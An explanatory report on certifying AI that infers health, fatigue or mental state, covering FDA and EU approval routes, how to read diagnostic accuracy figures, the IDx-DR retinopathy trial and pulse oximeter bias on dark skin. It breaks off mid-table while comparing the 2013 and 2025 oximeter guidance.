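# Medical device-style certification for AI that infers health, fatigue or mental state

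## How medical devices are approved, and how to read a test's accuracy

Some AI systems infer a person's health, fatigue or mental state from indirect signs. Software can detect eye disease in a photograph of the retina, or estimate from hospital records whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other products use steering to assess whether a driver is drowsy, or voice to assess whether a caller is depressed. Somebody then acts on the result, and the person it concerns often has no way to check it. A caller cannot tell from their own recording whether a depression score is right, and may not know the score exists.

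Patients cannot verify a blood test or a pacemaker for themselves, so the law requires manufacturers of many such products to show evidence to a regulator, or to a body the regulator has approved, before selling them. Such a requirement is a certification gate. A similar gate might also govern AI that infers people's health, fatigue or mental state, including products not sold as medicine. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), a chapter of an AI accountability report by the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, concluded that premarket review and post-market reporting deserve consideration for AI, "at least for high-risk systems, models, and uses". The chapter also acknowledged that premarket notification would burden developers and might deter some of them altogether.

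### From a stated purpose to a recall

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a legal category that includes software. The process starts from the intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for, who should use it and on whom. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a section of the federal regulations, defines the term by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer that intent from advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a disclaimer on the box does not by itself determine the intended use. But an authorized device does not gain a new intended use merely because the firm knows that doctors use it for something else.

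A product's intended use determines whether it is a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes several kinds of software that Congress has excluded from the definition. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for them. A doctor who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation can reject it, which a consumer alone with a phone usually cannot do. Some products meet the legal definition, but the regulator has stated that it will not enforce the requirements that apply to them, a practice called enforcement discretion.

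The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes by risk, according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I holds the lowest-risk products, and about 74% of its device types need no premarket notification. All devices are subject to "general controls", such as registering with the agency and reporting injuries. Class II adds "special controls" specific to the type of device. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists performance standards, special labelling, data requirements and patient registries among them. Class III adds premarket approval, the most demanding form of review. Class depends on intended use as well as risk, so the same voice-analysis model could be regulated as a device if sold as a screening test for depression but not if sold as a wellness diary.

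A device's class determines its premarket review, in which the regulator examines the evidence before sale. The maker has other duties for as long as the product is on the market. It must label the device with the information users need, and the FDA treats false or misleading labelling as a separate violation called misbranding. It must also run a quality system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing and producing the device. Since 2 February 2026 the US rules for quality systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* notes that the rules now specifically require risk management.

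Post-market surveillance, the collection and study of data on performance and harm after release, relies heavily on adverse event reports. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives manufacturers 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths they suspect a device contributed to. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, but FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that people under-report and that nobody has verified that the device caused the event. The agency also doesn't know how often people use the device, so it cannot calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone. These problems are probably worse for software that infers a condition, because when it misses one, no part breaks, and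 neither the patient nor the doctor may ever connect the error with the illness that appears a year later.

A company that finds a problem with a device may have to recall it. A recall can mean taking the device off the market, but FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* also lists adjusting its settings or changing its label as possible recalls. The FDA grades recalls from class I, the most serious, to class III, which is the reverse of its risk classes. Companies start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a company refuses, but it has rarely needed to.

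### Three US routes to market, and the European one

Most AI-enabled devices on the US market have come through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device statute. The applicant must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the applicant must also supply data showing that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data may come from patients, laboratory bench tests or software validation. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the maker's facilities first.

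A 510(k) applicant therefore proves only how its device compares with the predicate. If the evidence behind the predicate was thin, matching it proves little. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even earlier device, and the chain can end at a product that never went through premarket review and was on sale before the modern device law took effect on 28 May 1976.

A product with no predicate falls into class III automatically, however modest its risk. The De Novo route can move new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device out of class III. The applicant must show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The eCFR also requires the applicant to list the known risks to health and propose a mitigation for each. FDA's *De Novo Classification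 Request* gives a target of 150 days for a decision, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers to questions. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it.

A De Novo grant creates a new device type, and later companies can use the first product as a predicate in their own 510(k) applications. The special controls written for that first device are likely to set the standard for similar ones, according to *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023), advice from the US National Institutes of Health to inventors. For example, an order of 30 November 2026 added to the federal regulations a class II category for software that analyses images from a swallowable camera, with special controls against algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The classification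 had first applied in December 2023, almost three years before it was added to the regulations.

Premarket approval (PMA) is for class III devices, which sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or pose a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the "most stringent" type of application. The applicant cannot rely on another company's product and must supply "valid scientific evidence" that its own device is safe and effective. Evidence of effectiveness must come principally from well-controlled investigations. FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* rules out isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. It also tells applicants to discuss any differences by sex, race, ethnicity or age in their analysis and to include them on the label.

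The FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a PMA. These terms reflect differences in what the maker had to prove, but journalists and advertisers tend to call all three outcomes "FDA approved".

Under all three routes, the FDA judges a device at one point in time and, as the Congressional Research Service observes, expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA authorized the change in advance as part of a plan. The maker decides whether a change is that significant. AI systems are also subject to drift, a change in performance after release because people, data, practice or the system itself has changed. If a hospital starts treating older patients, unchanged software may perform worse there, and the rule on modifications does not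 cover this because the maker has not modified the device.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class applies to a notified body rather than a central agency. A notified body is usually a private certification company that a national authority designates and supervises. It audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the device's technical file, including the clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. The four risk classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa at least, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

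### What the accuracy figures mean

Whichever route a maker takes, the evidence for a diagnostic product usually includes accuracy figures, which are easy to misread. Investigators calculate them by comparing the system's output with a reference standard, the best available measure of the true condition. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) allows the standard to be one test or a combination of methods, including later follow-up of the patient. Sometimes experts have not agreed on a standard. This is a bigger obstacle for mental states than for most diseases, since the usual standard for depression is a clinician's interview, and two clinicians can disagree.

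If makers compare a test with something weaker than a reference standard, the guidance tells them to report "agreement" and avoid accuracy terms, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong." This warning applies to a 510(k) applicant who has compared a new test only with its predicate.

With a reference standard in hand, every person in a study falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and the system flags them, while false negatives (FN) have it and the system misses them. False positives (FP) do not have the condition but get a flag anyway, and true negatives (TN) do not have it and get none. Three measures follow:

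Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the condition whom the system flags.

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag.

Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the condition.

Makers usually advertise sensitivity and specificity. A person who has been flagged needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 10% of whom have the condition. The system correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 who have it. It also wrongly flags 1,800 of the 9,000 who do not. Only 800 of the 2,600 flags are right, or 31%. In a general population where 1% have the condition, about 4% of the same system's flags would be right.

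| Of 10,000 people | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 1,800 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 4% |

Nothing about the system has changed between the two columns. In general terms, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the condition:

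Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When a condition is uncommon, most people tested don't have it and could be falsely flagged, so better specificity raises the share of correct flags far more than better sensitivity does. In the 10% example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% would lift that share from 31% to 35%, while raising specificity by the same amount would lift it to 64%. Makers can often trade one for the other, because many systems compute a score and flag everyone above a cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

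A predictive value from a study can mislead for the same reason. *Estimates of accuracy*, from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, quotes a study of MRI scans for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The scans had a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 93%. Those three numbers are possible together only if more than half of the people in the study had fibrosis. If 1% had it, only about 9% of the people flagged by a test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have fibrosis. Overall accuracy, the percentage of all results that are correct, is even less informative, because at 1% prevalence a system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

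Sensitivity and specificity are estimates. In an example from the FDA guidance, a test is positive in 44 of 51 people with a condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. A larger study would narrow that range but would not correct bias caused by how the investigators chose participants. A study that compares very healthy people with severely ill ones leaves out the intermediate cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so the test appears more accurate than it will be in use. The guidance calls this spectrum bias and recommends including the whole range of disease and different demographic groups. External validation is a further safeguard for AI, in which a system is tested on people and at sites that played no part in building it.

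### Accuracy and benefit

A correct flag helps someone only if it leads to better action, by them or by others, than would have happened without it. The legal standard for a PMA partly addresses this. A device counts as effective if its use will produce "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for, which seems to require that it benefit them.

Evidence for diagnostic products, however, usually covers only accuracy. The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) separates diagnostic performance studies from clinical outcome studies. In a performance study, investigators collect the test's results but do not use them to guide care, according to the consultancy RegDesk's summary of the guidance. An outcome study follows what happens to patients when the results do guide their care. Performance studies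 are the general rule for diagnostics, and the FDA asks for outcome studies only in certain cases.

Approving a test on its accuracy alone is sensible where doctors already know what to do with a diagnosis. If a treatment prevents blindness in people with a given eye disease, a test that finds the disease accurately will probably do good, and requiring a trial to prove it would delay a useful product by years. The argument is much weaker where no established response exists, or where the flag goes to someone other than a doctor. Take the 2,600 people flagged in the example above. If each gets a quick and harmless follow-up examination, 800 learn of a condition they can treat and 1,800 spend an afternoon on an examination they didn't need. If the flags go to an employer who suspends people from work, 1,800 healthy people are wrongly suspended, and the 800 may get no treatment at all. The test's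 sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so a regulator can tell them apart only if the intended use it reviews states who will receive the flag and what they are supposed to do about it.

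## The AI eye-disease test approved after a prospective trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and it is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best before the person notices anything wrong, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get them on schedule. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's office for the disease without a clinician reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the product as LumineticsCore.

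An operator takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and prompts the operator to retake them if they are poor. Separate detectors then look for signs of the disease, such as bulges in tiny blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into a single result for the patient. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the doctor should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should come back for another test in 12 months.

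### The trial

IDx paid for the trial that supported the application and discussed its design and endpoints with the FDA beforehand. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. It excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Staff at the practices, none of whom had photographed an eye before, operated the camera after four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software before the trial started, then held the system, the images and the results and denied IDx access to them until the data were final.

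The trial compared the software's results with a reference standard based on better images than the software used. A certified photographer dilated each participant's pupils, took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and made an OCT scan, which shows swelling in the retina. These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, an independent centre that had long graded images for drug trials. Three readers, who did not know the software's results, graded each set of photographs on an established severity scale, and the majority grade counted.

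The investigators could compare the two results for 819 people. Of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, the software flagged 173, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The paper reports a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% after a correction for how participants were recruited. Partway through the trial, the investigators had begun seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes so that it would include enough cases. About 73% of the people the software flagged had more than mild retinopathy.

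IDx set thresholds in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both estimates exceeded them. The formal statistical tests used lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial does not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to the stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices and a less selected group of patients. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have thought the software missed 3 cases in 100, when the better estimate was 13.

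The software gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded, or about 4%. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Getting results for the other 96% required retakes for about a third of participants and eye drops to dilate the pupils for almost a quarter. The accuracy figures exclude the 33 and the people whom the reading centre could not grade, 73 participants in total. Black participants made up 47% of those excluded but 28% of the people analysed. The paper reports no statistically significant difference by race, but a gap that size would be worth checking in a larger study.

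### A narrow authorization

The FDA granted the De Novo request 89 days after IDx filed it. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the product to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinics may use it only with the Topcon NW400, the camera used in the trial. It is labelled for primary care clinics and patients without visual symptoms, and the FDA did not rely on any data from children. These limits follow the trial closely, so the evidence does not cover using another camera or testing a 15-year-old.

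Under the labelling, a doctor should refer a flagged patient immediately, retest or refer a patient who gets no result, and strongly encourage everyone else to repeat the test later. The labelling also carries a warning that the software does not check for other eye diseases, including glaucoma. This matters because a patient who hears that the test found nothing may skip a fuller examination. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them.

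The authorization created a new device type, and the eCFR lists the special controls that apply to every product of that type. Makers must supply clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, under the conditions in which people will use the device. They must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, provide a training programme and test whether it works. Another control requires a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In IDx's case, a change of that size triggers a new 510(k). None of the controls requires makers to measure accuracy after the product is on sale.

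By July 2026 the FDA had authorized eight products or versions of this type, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. The seven after IDx-DR all came through 510(k) clearance, but the special controls make the usual comparison with a predicate more demanding. When iHealthScreen sought clearance for iPredict-DR, with IDx-DR as the predicate, it ran a new prospective trial with 922 participants and used the Wisconsin centre for its reference standard. The FDA's clearance documents (2026) report a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 91.8%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEYE Health ran three prospective studies of its system in more than 1,200 patients.

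An update can need less evidence than the original device. Digital Diagnostics tested a 2022 version of IDx-DR, which had a new image-quality checker, on the images from the original trial, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed. Reusing old images is a cheap and reasonable way to check that an update has not broken anything, but it cannot detect drift because the images still come from the patients of 2017. A change of camera seems to require more evidence. For a version that works with a handheld camera, Digital Diagnostics ran a new prospective study at eight practices, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024).

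### What happened in clinics

The main argument for IDx-DR is that it can reach people who never get an eye examination, and a randomized trial called ACCESS tested whether it does. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to two groups. One group had the AI examination during a routine diabetes appointment, and the other received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group.

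The trial's design nearly guaranteed the 100% figure, because the AI group had the examination on the spot, which is also the product's practical advantage. The follow-up results are harder to interpret. The software flagged 25 people, of whom 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but that percentage is of everyone in the group, not only people who had just been told that something might be wrong. Similar numbers of people saw a specialist, 16 in the AI group and 18 in the referral group. None of those 18 had the disease, so the AI probably directed specialists' time to people more likely to need it.

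In ACCESS, a retina specialist who reviewed the images put the software's specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which imply that only about 10 of the 25 people it flagged had the disease. The software was less specific in these young people than in the adults of the first trial, and fewer of the young people had the disease. The FDA had not cleared the software for anyone aged 21 or under, and these results suggest that the age limit was sensible.

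A trial in Rwanda is a fairer test of whether instant results change what patients do, because an AI system had already flagged everyone it randomized. Of those who got their results at once, 51.5% went for specialist care, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images, according to a 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Evidence from American adults points the same way but is weaker. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins and found that AI screening was associated with a higher rate of going to eye care. They did not randomize the patients, and those in the AI group had been referred because of a positive or missing result, which itself gave them a reason to go.

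Missing results can be far more common outside a trial. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the product on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63.4% got a result. Staff could not obtain photographs of some patients, and the software rejected those of others. The investigators did not allow eye drops, or retakes once the software had rejected an image, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic. The software had probably not become worse, since the original version could analyse only 62.7% of participants in the American trial from their first, undilated photographs, according to the FDA's summary of the 2022 update. Retakes and eye drops raised that figure in the trial, so a clinic that skips them should expect something like the German rate.

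In Germany, the patients who got no result were older, and small pupils and cataracts were common obstacles. Practice also helped. The share of one medical student's photographs that were unusable fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

When the software did give the German patients a result, it rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist had in 41% of cases and as less severe in about 5%. Some of the higher ratings may reflect disease that the ophthalmologists missed. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of the cases identified by the research standard. But when ophthalmologists in the German study graded the same photographs as the software, the software still gave the higher grade in 44% of cases, so it does seem to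 tend toward overestimating severity. Many of these patients would also have been outside the software's intended use in the US, because the study accepted anyone with diabetes, including people already treated for retinopathy.

FDA authorization allowed Digital Diagnostics to sell its test, but few American patients have had an AI eye examination. Between 2021 and 2023, clinics billed for an AI exam in 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye imaging encounters, or 2.2%, according to research summarized by Eyes On Eyecare (2025), a trade publication. That is about 0.09% of adults with diabetes. The average payment in 2023 was $40.28, more than the $29.14 for having a physician read the images, but the researchers thought it too little to offset the cost of buying a camera and connecting it to a clinic's computers. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, and it accepts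 liability for the system by contract, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

### Why this condition was easy to certify

Diabetic retinopathy leaves physical marks that a camera can record. IDx-DR is designed to detect the same lesions that doctors look for. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk of racial bias, since a haemorrhage in the retina means the same thing in any patient. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by race, but with only 198 cases across all groups, it could have missed a moderate difference.

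Specialists had also agreed on how to grade the disease long before anyone built the software, so the FDA and IDx could discuss how accurate the product needed to be without first settling what counted as a case. The reference standard was still imperfect. OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, only six of whom the reading centre had identified from photographs. Including the cases seen only on the scans lowered the software's sensitivity slightly, to 85.9%.

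The input was unusually stable as well. Every patient had the same four photographs taken with the same model of camera, and the software rejected bad ones. In a separate study, operators put each of 24 people through the whole procedure 10 times, and 23 of them got the same result whenever the software gave one. A phone call or an hour of driving would be much harder to standardize.

Finally, doctors knew what to do with the result, which limited the harm from mistakes. The FDA reasoned that a false alarm leads to an eye examination the patient should be having every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening has a good chance of finding it. The argument about missed cases is weaker because it relies on patients coming back, and the product exists because so many do not. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to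 Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* reported that when the agency announced the decision, Malvina Eydelman, the FDA official responsible for eye devices, said about half of patients do not see their eye doctor yearly.

The trial compared two readings of each person's eyes from a single visit and did not follow patients afterward, so it could not show that IDx-DR saves anyone's sight. Most research on AI for retinal images still measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026). The FDA reasonably inferred IDx-DR's benefit from its accuracy and the known value of early treatment, but that inference holds only for patients who see a specialist. In ACCESS, 9 of the 25 people the software flagged had not seen one six months later.

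## Pulse oximeters that read less accurately on dark skin

The main IDx-DR trial compared results for 819 people but still could not rule out a moderate difference in accuracy by race. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, have needed far less evidence. Since 2013 the FDA has recommended that makers test them on at least 10 people, including two with dark skin. A pulse oximeter is not AI, but it is a certified device that infers a health state from an indirect signal. It uses a relationship its maker learned from a sample of people, and it can be consistently wrong about people unlike that sample.

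### How the device estimates oxygen

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much of each gets through. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs different amounts of red and infrared light depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. The amount of blood in the finger rises and falls with each heartbeat, while skin and bone stay the same. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part, then divides the red result by the infrared one. In principle this cancels out anything that absorbs a constant amount of light, including skin pigment.

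The device then converts this ratio into an oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. To work out the conversion, the maker has healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, draws blood from an artery at each stage and measures the true saturation in a laboratory analyser. The maker then calibrates the device by fitting a curve to these pairs of ratios and saturations.

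Pigment does not cancel out completely because the light-emitting diodes in most oximeters produce a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. This slightly changes the light that reaches the blood under dark skin. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength, removed the error in 18 people. The study is small, and some of its authors work for a company that develops oximeters. An experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, found that pigment makes red-light absorption respond less to changes in oxygen. On dark skin, the reading therefore falls too little as the patient's oxygen drops, so the error grows.

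### What the studies found

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Most early studies tested small groups of volunteers in laboratories. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites one such study, from 2005, as evidence that some devices perform differently on light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen saturations.

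The issue drew wide attention only during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared 10,789 oximeter readings with blood samples taken at about the same time. Among readings between 92% and 96%, which would reassure most doctors, the patient's true saturation was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Carolyn Hendrickson, who later worked on a large study of the same question, told Healio (2025) that the letter prompted more research in two years than the previous two decades had produced.

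Other hospital records showed the same pattern, though often with a smaller gap. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white ones. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% and 5.8%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found that a recent reading that matched a blood sample was weaker evidence that the next reading would be accurate if the patient was Black.

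It is harder to show that these errors delayed treatment. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found fairly consistent evidence that patients whose low oxygen goes undetected do worse. The evidence that Black patients with undetected low oxygen also receive poorer treatment was only "suggestive", because few studies existed and most examined the link indirectly. Some of the worse outcomes may also reflect how ill the patients were, since poor circulation is a sign of severe illness and also makes oximeters less accurate. Still, doctors use these readings to decide who gets oxygen, so some delay seems very likely.

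Most of this research used race as a stand-in for skin colour and relied on blood samples that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Two large recent studies measured skin colour directly and took the oximeter reading and blood sample at the same time. The first, EquiOx, included 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, 14% of them with dark skin, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. Oximeters often read too low, and the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) notes that this error was smaller in patients with darker skin. However, readings that were too high were more common in patients with dark skin, and these can hide an emergency, whereas a reading that is too low leads to an unnecessary check.

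The second study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. It used 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true saturation, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But even a small difference matters a great deal near a cut-off, and the health service had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in an estimated 1.2% to 26.9% of cases on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable with the Michigan ones, because Martin and colleagues calculated the share of low-oxygen cases that the device missed,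 while Sjoding's team calculated the share of reassuring readings that were wrong.

Some studies have found little or no effect. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of skin-tone bias in three oximeters at a Brazilian hospital, but could not exclude a small one. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022), a study of 75 healthy volunteers by staff of the manufacturer Masimo, reports average errors close to zero in both Black and white participants. Masimo says it calibrates its sensors on nearly equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned people. Sleep Review describes a later Masimo study that found no missed cases among 50 intensive care patients, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

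Masimo's results may not hold when circulation is poor. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* cites an independent test on volunteers. Among those with both dark skin and poor circulation, dangerously low oxygen went undetected in 30.2% of readings from a Masimo device and 7.9% of readings from a rival's. The size of the bias evidently depends on the device and the patient's condition, so the absence of bias in one model on healthy people is little evidence of how another model will perform in intensive care.

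### What clearance required

Oximeters for medical use are class II devices that reach the market through 510(k) clearance. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommends testing them on at least 10 healthy volunteers and collecting at least 200 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood measurement. The volunteers should have a range of skin colours, and at least two people or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, should be "darkly pigmented". The guidance does not specify how dark that is or how to measure it. The minimum for testing driver drowsiness systems under EU law is also 10 participants.

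Some makers seem not to have met even this standard, which is recommended but not legally required. Researchers searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Since 2016, only 25% of summaries contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance, according to Sleep Review. A maker could have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary, but then buyers had no way of knowing. The files of many AI-enabled devices have the same gap.

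The pass mark made the problem worse. The guidance judges accuracy by a single figure for all volunteers together, the root mean square error, or Arms. To calculate it, the maker squares the difference between each reading and the true value, averages the squares and takes the square root. For a fingertip clip the result should be no more than 3 percentage points. Arms combines two kinds of error, the consistent error (bias) and the random scatter around it:

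Arms² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose a maker tests an oximeter on 20 people, three of whom have dark skin, and takes the same number of readings from each. The random errors follow a normal distribution, with a scatter of 2.5 points for everyone. The device has no bias on light skin but reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin.

| | 17 people with light skin | 3 people with dark skin | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
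| Average error (points) | 0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Arms (points) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Chance of reading above 94% when the truth is 90% | 5% | 16% | 7% |

The device passes comfortably, yet it is about three times as likely to miss low oxygen in a person with dark skin. It would pass even if the maker had tested only people with dark skin, because Arms depends mostly on scatter, and a consistent error of 1.5 points barely changes it. In Martin and colleagues' real data, Arms also showed no clear pattern across skin tones, while the rate of missed cases rose steeply with darker skin.

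With only three dark-skinned volunteers in 20, a device with a much larger bias could also pass. If it read 4.2 points too high on dark skin, its overall Arms would still be just under 3. It would show above 94% more than half the time for a dark-skinned patient whose true saturation was 90%.

### Why incident reports did not reveal the error

When an oximeter shows 94% but the patient's true oxygen saturation is 90%, the reading is plausible and no alarm sounds, so nobody notices an error to report. The reassuring reading also gives the doctor less reason to order the blood test that would reveal the error. If the patient later deteriorates, staff are likely to attribute it to the illness.

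Even a doctor who orders the blood test and sees a four-point gap has little to report, because on a device that only just meets the FDA's limit, random scatter alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one reading in five. The bias becomes visible only when somebody collects thousands of paired oximeter and blood test results and sorts them by skin colour or race. Hospitals had the data to do this long before 2020, because they routinely store both, but nobody was required to make the comparison.

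Encouraging staff to report more errors might have made the data more misleading. Staff are more likely to notice a false alarm than a missed case, because they respond to the alarm and find that the patient is fine. Martin and colleagues found that false alarms were less common on darker skin, so a database of the errors staff noticed could have made oximeters appear to work better on dark skin.

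The background section of the FDA's 2025 draft, which explains why the agency acted, cites laboratory studies and clinical evidence discussed by its advisers but no incident reports. Finding an error that affects one group requires comparing a product's output with a reference standard for enough people in that group.

### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA issued a safety warning about oximeters in February 2021, met with its advisers in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance in January 2025. The draft would require a much larger test before clearance and set a separate limit on differences in accuracy between skin tones.

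| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
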